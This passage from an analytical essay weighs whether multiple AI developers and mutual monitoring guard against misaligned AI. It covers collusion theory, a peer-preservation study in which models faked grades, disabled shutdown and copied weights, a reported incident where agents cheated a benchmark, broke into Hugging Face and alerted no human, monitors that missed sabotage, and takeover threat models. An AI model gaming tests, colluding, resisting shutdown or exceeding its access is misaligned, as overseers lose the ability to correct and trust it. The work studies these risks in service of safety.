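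The faulty set-up gave the models the opportunity but does not explain why they took it. Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude kept referring to the internet as a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, dismissing evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

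The models also behaved differently. Gemini stopped when it realized the companies were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. When Anthropic replayed the Claude Mythos 5 incident with altered evidence, the model stopped only once the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer Claude models. So models from one developer can differ considerably, and retraining may reduce a fault without removing it.

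The incidents were also rare. Anthropic found its first three by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. To learn whether different companies' models share this fault, researchers would have to run them all through the same flawed test and count how often each goes ahead. Publicly reported incidents can't show this because they leave out the runs in which nothing happened.

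In one follow-up test, Anthropic tried new monitors that review a model's reasoning after the event for signs of sabotage and extreme recklessness. The monitors caught the other incidents they were tested on but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because its reasoning led them to treat the systems as simulated. Other safeguards would have caught that incident. So a checker can pick up an error from the system it is checking, even if it didn't start with the same blind spot.

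### Shared mistakes and shared aims

Two systems can make the same mistakes while pursuing different or even opposing goals. The three studies don't show that models from different companies would pursue a common goal, and Anthropic found no sign in its incidents of coordination between agents or of goals beyond the assigned task.

Developers could also fail at the same time and still produce systems with conflicting aims. Suppose two companies use the same flawed training method, and one company's AI ends up seeking money while the other's seeks praise. Neither misaligned system is a trustworthy guardian, but each may have reason to expose the other, as Mijic's self-interested advisers would. If both want the same outcome, they have little reason to do so.

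There is strong evidence that models from different companies often share blind spots. This weakens mutual checking even when every system is honest, because a system can't report a fault it doesn't recognize. Shared training methods make it plausible that alignment methods would also fail at several companies together, but there is much less evidence on this, because nobody can yet measure a system's aims as reliably as its exam answers. Evidence that separately built systems would adopt the same harmful aim is weaker still.

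### The double effect of correlation

Correlation weakens mutual checking, but it also reduces the risk that each new developer adds, as the urn argument showed. The table extends that example to five developers, each with a 5% risk of failure, and shows how many fail. In the partly correlated case, there is again a one-in-ten chance that the common methods are flawed, and if they are, each developer has a 50% chance of failure.

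| Outcome with five developers | Independent failures | Partly correlated | All fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one misaligned AI | 23% | 9.7% | 5% |
| Most of the five misaligned | 0.1% | 5% | 5% |
| All five misaligned | under 0.0001% | 0.3% | 5% |

As failures become more correlated, the chance that at least one AI is misaligned falls, but the chance that most or all of them are misaligned rises. People are therefore safer with correlated failures if a single misaligned AI can cause a catastrophe. If a majority of aligned systems can contain the rest, people are much safer when failures are independent, because most of the systems are then misaligned in only about one in a thousand cases.

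Safety advocates can't treat failures as both fully shared and fully independent, and defenders of decentralization have a similar problem. If they want diverse systems to check one another, they have to accept that diversity gives misalignment more ways to arise. They can't dismiss this added risk by arguing that all developers use the same methods, because shared methods would also remove most of the benefit of having many systems check one another.

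Racing can still increase risk even if developers' failures are correlated. If competition makes every developer more careless, each developer's own risk rises, and so does every figure in the table.

How much new risk and protection another developer adds depends on how different its work is. A company that retrains a popular open model by standard methods probably adds little of either, while a company with its own data, methods and testers adds more of both. Chen reached a similar conclusion about combining models for ordinary work, where the gains came from models that failed on different questions, not from adding more models.

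## Whether AI systems would expose or help one another

A monitor that recognizes a fault still has to report it. Roko Mijic's scheme depends on at least one adviser reporting a plotter, but his critic expected copies of a scheming model to keep quiet because they share its aims. For years people argued about this mostly from theory and historical analogy. Researchers have since tested whether models protect one another, and for several days in July 2026, any of about 1,200 AI agents could have tried to alert people to what the others were doing.

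### Bargains between AIs

Two companies that trade with each other have to negotiate, enforce contracts and guess what the other is hiding. They can avoid some of this by merging, but the merged company has to keep its managers and staff working for the company and not for themselves. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, argued that two AIs face the same choice and might find merging much more attractive. By merging he meant something like building a third AI to pursue the aims of both, and such an AI would have no staff who might put their own interests first.

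Merging would also help AIs keep promises that nobody can enforce. Suppose country A would win a war against country B with 90% probability, and the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. Both would do better to roll a ten-sided die, with A taking over B on nine of the ten faces. But if nothing binds A to the result, it can lose the roll and attack anyway. B's chance of being taken over then rises from 90% to 99%, so B has no reason to agree, and they may fight a war that both wanted to avoid. AIs that could inspect each other, or build a joint successor that both trusted, might be able to keep such a bargain.

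AIs that settled their disputes by merging wouldn't need courts or property law to keep peace among themselves, so people couldn't count on AIs having a stake in those institutions. An AI that lets people switch it off or change its aims would also make a poor partner for other AIs, because people could make it break its promises. AIs under human control might therefore lose out to AIs that aren't.

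A forum post, *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, disputes the assumption that they would. To merge their aims, AIs would need utility functions, explicit formulas that rank possible outcomes, and it seems less and less likely that they will have them. Reading each other's code may not help either. The post compares this to people using each other's brain scans to cooperate, which would require understanding the scans far better than we do now.

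Enforcement might even be harder among AIs than among people. A person has a body that the police can find, while a program that can copy itself to another computer could break a promise and disappear. AIs may also differ from one another much more than people do, which would make them harder for one another to predict. Believers in merging answer that developers will try many kinds of AI, and that those able to make reliable deals will have an advantage. That is a reason to expect the ability to appear at some point, but not necessarily while people are still in charge.

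### The division of Africa

AIs might not need to merge to cooperate. European powers fought one another for centuries, yet they divided up most of Africa with little fighting among themselves. An African ruler who thought that laws kept the peace in Europe, and that signing treaties and joining alliances would bring his own people the same protection, would have been disastrously wrong. AIs with different designs, owners and aims might likewise compete fiercely, even fight, and still reach a deal that leaves people out.

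The comparison with European colonial wars counts directly against Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's hope that people could keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do. Europeans had many local allies in these wars and often excluded them from the settlement afterwards.

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economics of AI, accepts that AIs will eventually coordinate with one another much better than people can. But he thinks this ability will grow gradually and vary between AIs, and he expects people to hand over control of the world when AIs coordinate only modestly better than humans. He concludes that people don't have to solve the problem of a flawless coalition of AIs, because none will exist while people are in charge. If AIs did begin to increasingly act as one, he argues, the change would be gradual and visible, and people could pull back before the harm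 became extreme.

Barnett also argues that systems of law and trade arise fairly reliably among parties with unequal strength and different goals. Even the strong usually lose less by working within the law than by going to war. A group whose members cooperate especially well can live under a legal system without overthrowing it.

This is a good answer to the idea that AIs will merge as soon as they become clever, but a weaker answer to the colonial comparison. The colonial powers were run by humans, so they had only human ability to coordinate. They succeeded because they were much stronger than the people they conquered and had something to gain by not fighting each other over the spoils. AIs in that position might also succeed with modest coordination. Barnett's point about law applies to such AIs, but only while they would lose more by breaking the law than by keeping it.

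### Making collusion fragile

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, treats collusion among AI systems as a design problem. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* reprints part of his argument, which begins with AI systems that answer questions with superhuman competence but might answer deceptively in pursuit of aims nobody gave them. He asks how engineers could combine such systems into a larger one that answers honestly, assuming any of the parts might collude. He claims that collusion can be robust or fragile, depending on conditions the engineers control.

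One of those conditions is that the systems have different jobs and aren't copies. One system proposes a plan and another criticizes it, or one designs a device and another tests it. Engineers can also limit what each system knows. Without a shared clock, for example, the systems can't time a joint move. Auditors can save a system's state, copy it to an isolated computer and run it repeatedly from the same point with small changes, looking for lies. A system that can't tell these trials from real use risks being caught every time it deceives.

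Suppose one AI writes a program with a hidden flaw, and another AI reviews it and gets credit for every flaw it finds. To collude, the reviewer must work out that the flaw is deliberate, guess that the author wants it kept, and trust that no other reviewer will report it first. If it is unsure of any of these, reporting the flaw is safer.

Critics replied that if engineers split intelligence into separate services, either the pieces will be too weak to matter, or one of them will be so capable that it raises the whole alignment problem by itself. Drexler answered that collusion between the parts is fragile no matter how intelligent they are. Another critic asked what use a safe arrangement of this kind would be if somebody else built a more dangerous AI six months later. Any method that works only for the people who choose to use it has this problem, and having many developers means there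 are more people who might not use it.

A more sympathetic reader found Drexler's case convincing for carefully designed systems with many parts, but not for an unconstrained contest between two AIs. This reader expected the probability that two AIs collude when debating before a human judge to approach 1 as they become superintelligent.

Competition alone doesn't create Drexler's conditions. Having many developers provides different kinds of AI, but someone still has to assign the AIs roles, restrict their communication and run the audits. A single company could meet most of the conditions by using its rivals' models as critics and testers. So Drexler's argument supports having several independent sources of AI, but it gives little support to the idea that AIs will check one another if people just release many of them.

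### Models that protect a colleague

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested whether a model would work against its users to protect another AI. They told each model only that the other AI existed and how it had behaved in the past, and did not ask the model to protect it. The eight models came from six companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

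The researchers used six scenarios. In one, the model had to grade a year of company accounts that another agent, its peer, had handled. The accounts showed steady losses, so the rules required a C, which meant the peer would be shut down. The researchers checked whether the model gave a better grade. In another scenario, the model could edit the settings file that controlled the peer's shutdown. In a third, it was clearing a server that held the peer's weights and could secretly copy them somewhere else. The researchers also varied the peer's record, giving it a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

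All eight models sometimes protected the peer by putting deliberate errors into their work, disabling the shutdown, behaving well only when they thought someone was watching, or copying the weights to another server. They did so even for uncooperative peers, but more often for cooperative ones. The highest rate that Potter and colleagues found was 99%, which was not typical. The models also resisted their own shutdown more strongly when a peer was present. The two Claude models sometimes obstructed the user openly instead, by refusing the task on the grounds that shutting down the peer would be unethical.

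Other researchers later repeated parts of the study with five of the eight models, running each combination of model, scenario and peer record 50 times. In most scenarios, models again gave more protection to peers that had been better colleagues. The sizes of the effects were less stable. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, while those for Gemini 3 Flash were sometimes more than 20 points away. When made to reason for longer before acting, Gemini protected its peers more, while GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 protected them less.

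They also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. Across the four models they tried, the human got about as much protection as the AI. This makes it unlikely that the models were loyal to AIs as such, as they would need to be to conspire against people. They may instead be reluctant to cause a colleague's removal, an attitude common in the human writing they learned from. But AIs that go easy on all their colleagues still can't be relied on to check one another.

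Training may hide a model's tendency to protect its peers without removing it. The same study followed a small open model, OLMo, through three stages of training. Its total misbehaviour across the four types barely changed, at 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 percentage points. But copying of weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 points, while faking good behaviour for an observer rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A developer who tested only for copied weights would have concluded that the training had worked. This was one small model, though, and in the Qwen family, larger models generally protected their peers less than smaller ones did.

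It is uncertain how well these results predict what models do in real use. Google DeepMind found that prompt wording drives some of the results in which models seem to preserve themselves, and scenarios about preserving a peer could have the same weakness. In the peer scenarios, the link between a bad grade and a shutdown is prominent, and a model may treat it as a hint about what matters.

In the study, models from six companies shared the tendency, so using a model from a different company as the inspector doesn't remove it. But each model acted alone, so the experiments don't show whether two systems would agree on a plan or keep a bargain.

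### The message board

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 planned together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote for themselves.

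OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program by using one particular flaw. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Many of the tasks, an estimated 30% to 40% according to the benchmark's creators, were impossible because the flaw can't be used that way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

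On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task found a way to leave notes that other agents could read, and used it to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one reasoned on finding it. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents were trying to get passing scores on tasks they couldn't solve. They quickly worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but believed that a grader would read their records and reject any answer they hadn't reached in the intended way. OpenAI hadn't included that check, so the agents could have submitted the answers. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to deceive the nonexistent grader. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search, since many of them hoped to find information there about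 how the grading worked.

The agents organized themselves quickly. One agent with a large computing budget gave out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and agents that received them often passed on parts of the work. The agents also developed conventions for claiming a job, pausing the others and vetoing a plan.

Some agents also took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing. One went ahead after being told to do so only if it accepted "permadeath". Another hesitated to give up its remaining budget, and a third pressed it to keep its promise because the result would help hundreds of others. METR didn't notice any agents enjoying the benefits of joint work while leaving the effort to others, which is a problem in large groups of people. This is the best evidence so far for theorists who expect AIs to cooperate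 more easily than people. However, the sacrifices were often smaller than they sound, because many of these agents had already concluded that they would fail. One reasoned before volunteering, "Our own utility maybe already near zero."

In other respects the cooperation was clumsy. Agents ignored requests to pause and overwrote one another's work. One announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody answered. Another accidentally impersonated a fellow agent and triggered an action nobody wanted. After that, at least 19 agents began signing their messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them, though at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it. The agents behaved much more like a hurried, poorly coordinated group than a single merged mind, which fits well with Barnett's picture of coordination that improves by degrees.

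The attack on Hugging Face began in earnest on 11 July. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours joined in, and about 700 agents took part altogether. METR had an AI system sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Agents could give more than one reason. Ninety-seven mentioned information about the grader or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. Most of them, then, were pursuing a goal they happened to share more than they were acting out of loyalty to the group.

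### Objections, but no alarm

Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and a few acted on this. One decided that another agent's activity was malicious and stayed out. OpenAI quotes others that left the group, including one that said "clearly unethical. We won't." It also reports that some agents took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data.

Agents sometimes restrained one another too. One had gained access to an email account and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the board to approve or veto the plan. Agent 38148C vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people to get around security), and the first agent dropped it. 38148C had itself found the login details used to begin the attack on Hugging Face.

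More often the group weakened an agent's scruples. One agent wrote that it shouldn't do unauthorized harm to real systems, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on as if someone in authority had approved. A different agent knew that the attack was outside the intended scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In Mijic's scheme, the presence of other AIs gives each one a reason to behave, but many of these agents used it as an excuse to misbehave.

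No agent alerted a human. An automated search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered doing so. According to METR, some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. Some reported problems to the message board, as if it were the proper authority.

If each of the 700 attackers had had an independent 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance that all would stay silent would have been less than one in a thousand. Either the chance was far lower than 1%, or the agents' choices weren't independent. Both are likely, because about 95% of the agents in the attack ran the same model, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Since most of the agents had the same training and faced much the same situation, 700 of them provided far fewer than 700 independent chances that someone would be alerted.

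The silence is less damaging to Mijic's proposal than it first appears, because his advisers would be assigned to watch one another, given a person to report to and rewarded for doing so. OpenAI's agents had none of these. The incident shows that agents can't be expected to raise the alarm unprompted, but developers could easily provide a reporting channel and train models to use it. It is unknown whether agents would use it if hundreds of their peers opposed it.

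The setting also lacked protections that OpenAI gives its public products. In a test after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of ordinary ChatGPT. Behavior also depended heavily on the setting in the experiments on peers.

### How the break-in came to light

People had early warnings. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training had begun leaving notes for one another in May, and a team inside the company noticed some of this late that month. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents on the same benchmark that were using an improvised message board, and advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI's repair of the damaged system also erased the messages. The company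 restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents built a new board the next day.

This casts some doubt on Barnett's expectation that people will see coordination growing and pull back in time. The signs appeared gradually and visibly, as he predicts, and some people at OpenAI saw them. But the leaders responsible for handling security incidents didn't understand what the communication between agents meant. It was a new kind of problem, and they may do better next time.

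Language models helped Hugging Face discover the intrusion by sorting through its security signals and picking out the pattern that revealed the attack, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). When commercial models refused to analyse the attack, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. With it, the company went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days.

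Hugging Face had shut the agents out by 13 July, but it still didn't know whose model was responsible when it published its account on 16 July. OpenAI's systems flagged suspicious activity on 19 July. The company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July. OpenAI therefore didn't know for about a week after the worst of the attack that its own agents had carried it out.

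OpenAI already had AI monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it hadn't switched them on for these tests. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight and has an interest in showing that its safeguards work, but the estimate fits the rest of the evidence. The only AI systems that exposed others in this case were ones that people had assigned to do so, that worked for the intended victim, and that were separate from the group they were watching.

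### Copies and rivals

The incident is strong evidence about how copies of one model treat one another, but much weaker evidence about how different models would. The agents often immediately understood messages so compressed that an outsider could hardly follow them. METR suggests that they shared a lot of context because they were the same or similar models doing similar tasks. Agents from rival companies could also communicate in English, but they might find it harder to guess what one another meant or would do.

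The other 5% or so of the attackers ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. So the cooperation extended to a second model, though one from the same company. None of these roughly 35 agents raised the alarm, but the group is too small for us to conclude much from that. If each had had an independent 5% chance of raising it, all of them would still have kept quiet about one time in six.

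Other companies' agents may well develop the same habit. OpenAI believes the habit grew out of training in which models learn to divide work among themselves, and its rivals train models for teamwork too. METR also notes reports of improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents. This would be another correlated failure, with agents from each developer inclined to team up when they shouldn't. But agents from different companies might not join forces, especially if their tasks put them in competition. OpenAI's agents had a common problem to solve, and what helped one usually helped the rest.

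METR's investigation was also a small, unplanned test of how an AI reviews the behaviour of related models. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These reviewers often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen login details to submit malicious changes to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description, and the reviewer failed to make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second reviewer to check, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the behaviour.

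METR found no case in which its reviewers lied, but couldn't rule it out. Goel and colleagues found similar leniency when models graded answers from models like themselves. Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2, a model from a different developer, Z.ai, but nobody gave both models the same transcripts, so it isn't known whether GLM-5.2 would have judged more strictly. Z.ai's models share the general reluctance to condemn other models, since an earlier one, GLM 4.7, was among the eight that protected their peers.

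The sensible choice for monitoring a company's AI agents is still an AI that another developer trained, that can't communicate with those agents, and that has a clear duty to report to a person. Independent developers make such a monitor available, but the company has to install it. In July 2026, OpenAI hadn't switched on even its own monitor.

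## Whether defenders could contain a misaligned AI

A monitor that reports a misaligned AI gives people a chance to stop it, but they may still fail. If most AI systems are trustworthy and help people against one that isn't, the outcome depends on the offense-defense balance, meaning how much easier or harder it is to attack than to defend with equal resources. It also depends on how far ahead the misaligned system is and how fast AI is improving.

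### The timing model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who tentatively prefer a world of many AI systems to a world dominated by one, modelled when an AI could permanently disable a rival. Attack time is how long the attacker needs to plan and carry out an attack. Defense time is how long the rival needs to prepare a defense that works. The lag is how far the rival's development runs behind the attacker's. The attack succeeds if

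attack time < lag + defense time.

Suppose an attack takes 12 weeks and a defense takes 6. If the defender starts 4 weeks after the attacker, it is ready in week 10 and survives. If it starts 8 weeks after, it is ready in week 14, which is two weeks too late, even though it works twice as fast as the attacker.

The model also includes takeoff time, the time a new AI needs before it can attack or defend. It is the same for both sides in the model, so it cancels out. Faster AI can still change the result by shortening attacks and defenses. If both take a quarter as long and the lag stays at 4 weeks, a defender that would have survived now loses.

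| Attack time | Defense time | Lag | Defender ready | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 6 weeks | 4 weeks | week 10 | defender survives |
| 12 weeks | 6 weeks | 8 weeks | week 14 | attack succeeds |
| 3 weeks | 1.5 weeks | 4 weeks | week 5.5 | attack succeeds |
| 3 weeks | 1.5 weeks | 1 week | week 2.5 | defender survives |

Nobody knows these times in advance. If each estimate in the top row could easily be off by two or three weeks, the attacker has roughly a 30% chance of winning even in that case. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider someone who expects the lag to be months long but expects attacks and defenses to take only days. On their illustrative numbers, that person should be at least 92% confident that the leading AI could defeat its rival.

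Nick Bostrom thought the shape of the takeoff mattered too. If an AI takes nine months to get from human level to the point where it drives most of its own improvement, and three more to reach superintelligence, a project with a six-month lead finishes three months before its rival reaches that point. The timing model leaves this out because an attack's success in it depends only on whether it beats the deadline, not on how strong the two sides are. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape would matter if relative strength affected the chance of success.

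An AI that could win might still decide not to attack. Suppose it values victory at 100, leaving its rivals alone at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It should then attack only if its chance of victory is above 60%. If its rivals could punish a failed attack so severely that it counted as −100, the threshold would rise to 80%. Having more rivals can also deter an attack. An attacker with an independent 90% chance of beating each rival has only a 59% chance of beating all five. But if the five share a security flaw, an attack that beats one may beat them all.

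The model describes a fight between AI systems, and its makers doubt that it fits one between an AI and humanity. People have no takeoff, so it's unclear what their lag would be, and disempowering them would probably look more like a conventional war than a single decisive hack. The model therefore shows when the AI systems guarding people might survive. Their survival is necessary for this kind of protection but may not be sufficient.

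### Turning a lead into power

To gain a decisive strategic advantage, an AI has to improve much faster than its rivals and then turn its greater ability into power before they catch up.

The way AI is developed today makes rapid self-improvement difficult. Each further gain from training tends to need a much larger increase in computing power, so an AI that improved itself might gain less from each round. New chips and power stations take months or years to arrive, however capable the AI is. But an AI could avoid some of these delays if it learned new skills as it worked, as people do, or if it mainly improved the software around its model.

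A misaligned AI would also need time to turn its abilities into power. Elections come years apart, and earning enough money to buy up the world's computing power would probably take longer than a lead of a few months. A pathogen aimed at a rival's staff might take weeks or months to prepare. The quickest route is probably to break into the rival's computers. The AI could then delete the competing model or plant small errors that spoil its training unnoticed. Computer security therefore matters even to people who worry mostly about other weapons, because it may determine whether any AI systems are left to defend against those weapons.

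### Why attack may be easier

Unlike people, who cannot recover from being killed, an AI can restore itself from a copy. It is also easier to destroy a building with explosives than to construct one that withstands them. Even very well-protected people remain vulnerable, and assassins have killed about 8% of US presidents in office.

Deterrence has prevented nuclear war so far, but few countries have nuclear weapons, and each could expect to know who had attacked it. If a hundred AI systems could all invent new weapons, an attacker might hide its role or make the attack look like somebody else's. Defenders would then find it hard to make a credible threat of retaliation.

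The record of bioterrorism is more reassuring. In an August 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander notes that the median attack by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list killed no one. Most of the classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, don't scale up well. But the median is a poor guide to the rare worst case. Death tolls have also been low partly because most bioterrorists were unskilled, and a highly capable AI might not share that weakness.

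Some defenses would almost certainly work against a misaligned AI. Governments could destroy the most advanced computing hardware, control who uses it, or agree by treaty to stop developing advanced AI. All of these require a central authority to decide who may build AI, so relying on them would mean giving up decentralized development.

### Copying the attacker's strategy

Defenders might make up for these disadvantages by having far more resources. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) describes the idea that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain influence, a group of people with similar resources has one that works about as well. If so, misalignment gives an AI no special advantage. In Christiano's example, a misaligned AI controls 1% of resources and people control the other 99%. If people split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI,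 each group could copy whatever the AI does to gain influence. By symmetry, people should end up with about 99% of the influence over the future.

Christiano and his critics identified several ways defenders could fail to contain a misaligned AI. The most obvious is that people can't copy a very capable AI's strategy without an aligned AI of similar ability. If alignment makes a system slower or more expensive, each human group gets less from the same resources.

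If a misaligned AI plans a single unstoppable first strike, the matching strategy is to destroy the AI first, but people can't do that if they don't know it exists. Some people may not try to compete at all, or may hand their resources to an AI that only seems trustworthy. An AI that cares only about the distant future can also save and invest everything, while people want to live well now too. Christiano thought this would give misaligned AI a one-time advantage but wouldn't undermine the basic argument. A critic answered that even a one-time advantage could deprive humanity of much of the future's value.

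The same critic feared that an aligned AI would go along with its users' mistakes, while a misaligned one would exploit them. Christiano replied that an aligned AI wouldn't have to follow its users' business ideas. It could gather resources as skilfully as any misaligned AI, as long as the users stayed in control of those resources. They kept disputing, among other things, how people would judge whether they were still in control of something they couldn't fully understand.

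The assumption also works best when one side's loss is exactly the other's gain, which isn't true of war. Suppose people value winning at 3, a world run by the AI at 2 and mutual destruction at 0, while the AI values winning at 3 and everything else at 0. People move first and can attack, wait or surrender. Whoever attacks has a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of destroying both sides. If people wait, the AI gets the same choice, and if it waits too, each side has a 50% chance of winning.

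The AI would attack, because attacking is worth 1.8 to it (60% of 3) and waiting is worth 1.5. People therefore expect 1.2 from waiting, 1.8 from attacking first and 2 from surrendering. Their best option is to surrender, even though they had the same options as the AI and could use them first. They lose because they consider mutual destruction worse than defeat and the AI doesn't. If they valued a world run by the AI at less than 1.8, attacking would be better for them than surrendering.

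These exceptions matter less when defenders have vastly more resources than the AI. Ninety-nine groups can make many mistakes and still beat one AI in a contest over markets or computing power. But extra resources may not help once a surprise attack or a believable threat of mutual destruction has succeeded.

### Buterin's defensive program

People could try to shift the offense-defense balance toward defense. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls his program for doing this d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". As he explains in *d/acc* (2025), the aim is to speed up technology that protects people more than it helps anyone attack them, without giving more power to central authorities. He divides this work into physical, biological, computer and information defense.

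Buterin thinks defense and decentralization depend on each other. Small self-governing communities can survive where defense is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland. If attack is easy, he expects a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest.

His main example is a pandemic in 2042. Monitoring wastewater and social media has already stopped two outbreaks. When a new virus gets through, people download an update that lets their pocket air testers detect it. Air filters in buildings slow its spread, and laboratories anywhere can follow open instructions for making a vaccine. About 60% of people wear masks when their tester beeps and stay home if they test positive. Each infected person then infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies out within two months. These defenses work without anyone having to identify the attacker or control who owns a laboratory.

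Buterin, one of the best-known supporters of decentralization, criticizes people who want decentralized AI but neglect defense. He writes that their approach may prevent a human dictatorship but has no good answer to the risk of AIs disempowering humanity. On this point he agrees with the safety advocates. He wants protection that works "without assuming that 'the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge'".

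The program has some practical support. The startup incubator Entrepreneur First set up its own program for companies working on defensive technology, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that interviewed Buterin for its podcast.

The objection Buterin found most compelling was that the world may not have its air filters and secure software ready in time if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three. He therefore considered what he would support if the danger were that close, beginning with legal liability, mainly for people who use AI. He also suggested making owners liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give everyone a reason to secure their computers and laboratories.

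If that weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips might run only if three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all signed an approval every week. It would cover all chips or none, so the three bodies couldn't favour one company or country. This scheme is less decentralized than the rest of his program, because any one of the three could stop almost all advanced AI development.

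In a later essay, *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025), he applied his approach to a well-known scenario in which a misaligned AI kills everyone. The scenario includes technology powerful enough to cure cancer and even aging by 2029. Buterin argued that defenders would then have extraordinary technology too, so a biological attack would be much less certain to succeed than the scenario assumes.

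Whether defenders could contain a misaligned AI depends on who designs the defenses. In the scenario, the best AI systems are allied with one another and would develop most of the new technology. They could fail to produce the crucial defense, or produce one that didn't work. A simple air filter is reassuring partly because people can test it without an AI's help. For more complicated defenses, people would need several truly independent AI developers, and evidence that models share blind spots suggests that this independence would be harder to achieve.

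### Alexander's six months

Alexander was an early critic of openness, but in 2026 he wrote that he was neutral about open weights. He doubted they would last and preferred to wait and see rather than spend political capital on a ban.

One reason was that the best closed models had stayed about six months ahead of the best open ones for several years. If developers align the closed models, those models would have about six months to warn people about a dangerous open model and help them prepare. He expected the offense-defense balance to favour defenders even after that. The computing power needed for training, which he hadn't foreseen in 2015, also limits what users of open models can build.

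In this case the trustworthy AI is ahead, so the lag works in its favour. The timing condition from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein becomes

attack time + lag < defense time.

If the attack takes 4 weeks and the misaligned AI is 26 weeks behind the defenders' AI, the defenders have 30 weeks to prepare. That is plenty of time to fix most software, but too little if the defense is a vaccine that takes a year. They get the full 30 weeks only if they start as soon as their own AI makes the danger clear.

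The lead may be shrinking. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested how well models could break into computers. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that recent open models performed like closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The best open model, GLM-5.2, was 4 months behind on 70 short tasks and almost 7 months behind on a long simulated attack, which the institute considered weaker evidence because it had fewer tests of that kind. Alexander's figure is therefore about right for this one skill, but his expectation that the lead will last is less certain.

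His other reason was that he thinks governments hate preparing for disasters but react strongly after the first one. He argued that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective, and that a small attack in between would lead governments to act. He acknowledged that attacks might be so rare that none happened in that period. Going from twice to a thousand times takes about nine doublings, which would take four and a half years if effectiveness doubled every six months, but nine months if it doubled every month.

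Alexander didn't apply this reasoning to a takeover by superintelligent AI. He expected such an AI to hide its intentions until it was ready to win, so there might be no small disaster to learn from. Aligning it could also take years of research, which would have to begin before the threat was visible. His neutrality on open weights therefore applies to criminals and weaker AI systems, and doesn't mean he thinks defenders could contain every misaligned AI.

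### Evidence from computer security

Finding software flaws helps both attackers, who can exploit them, and defenders, who can fix them. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds the same proportion of them. If each finds 10%, the attacker knows about 9 flaws, on average, that the defender has missed. That number rises to 25 if each finds half, then falls to 9 at 90% and 1 at 99%. AI that makes flaws easier to find can therefore make software less safe for a time and safer later. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein likewise cite research suggesting that small investments in computer security favour attackers, while very large ones may favour defenders.

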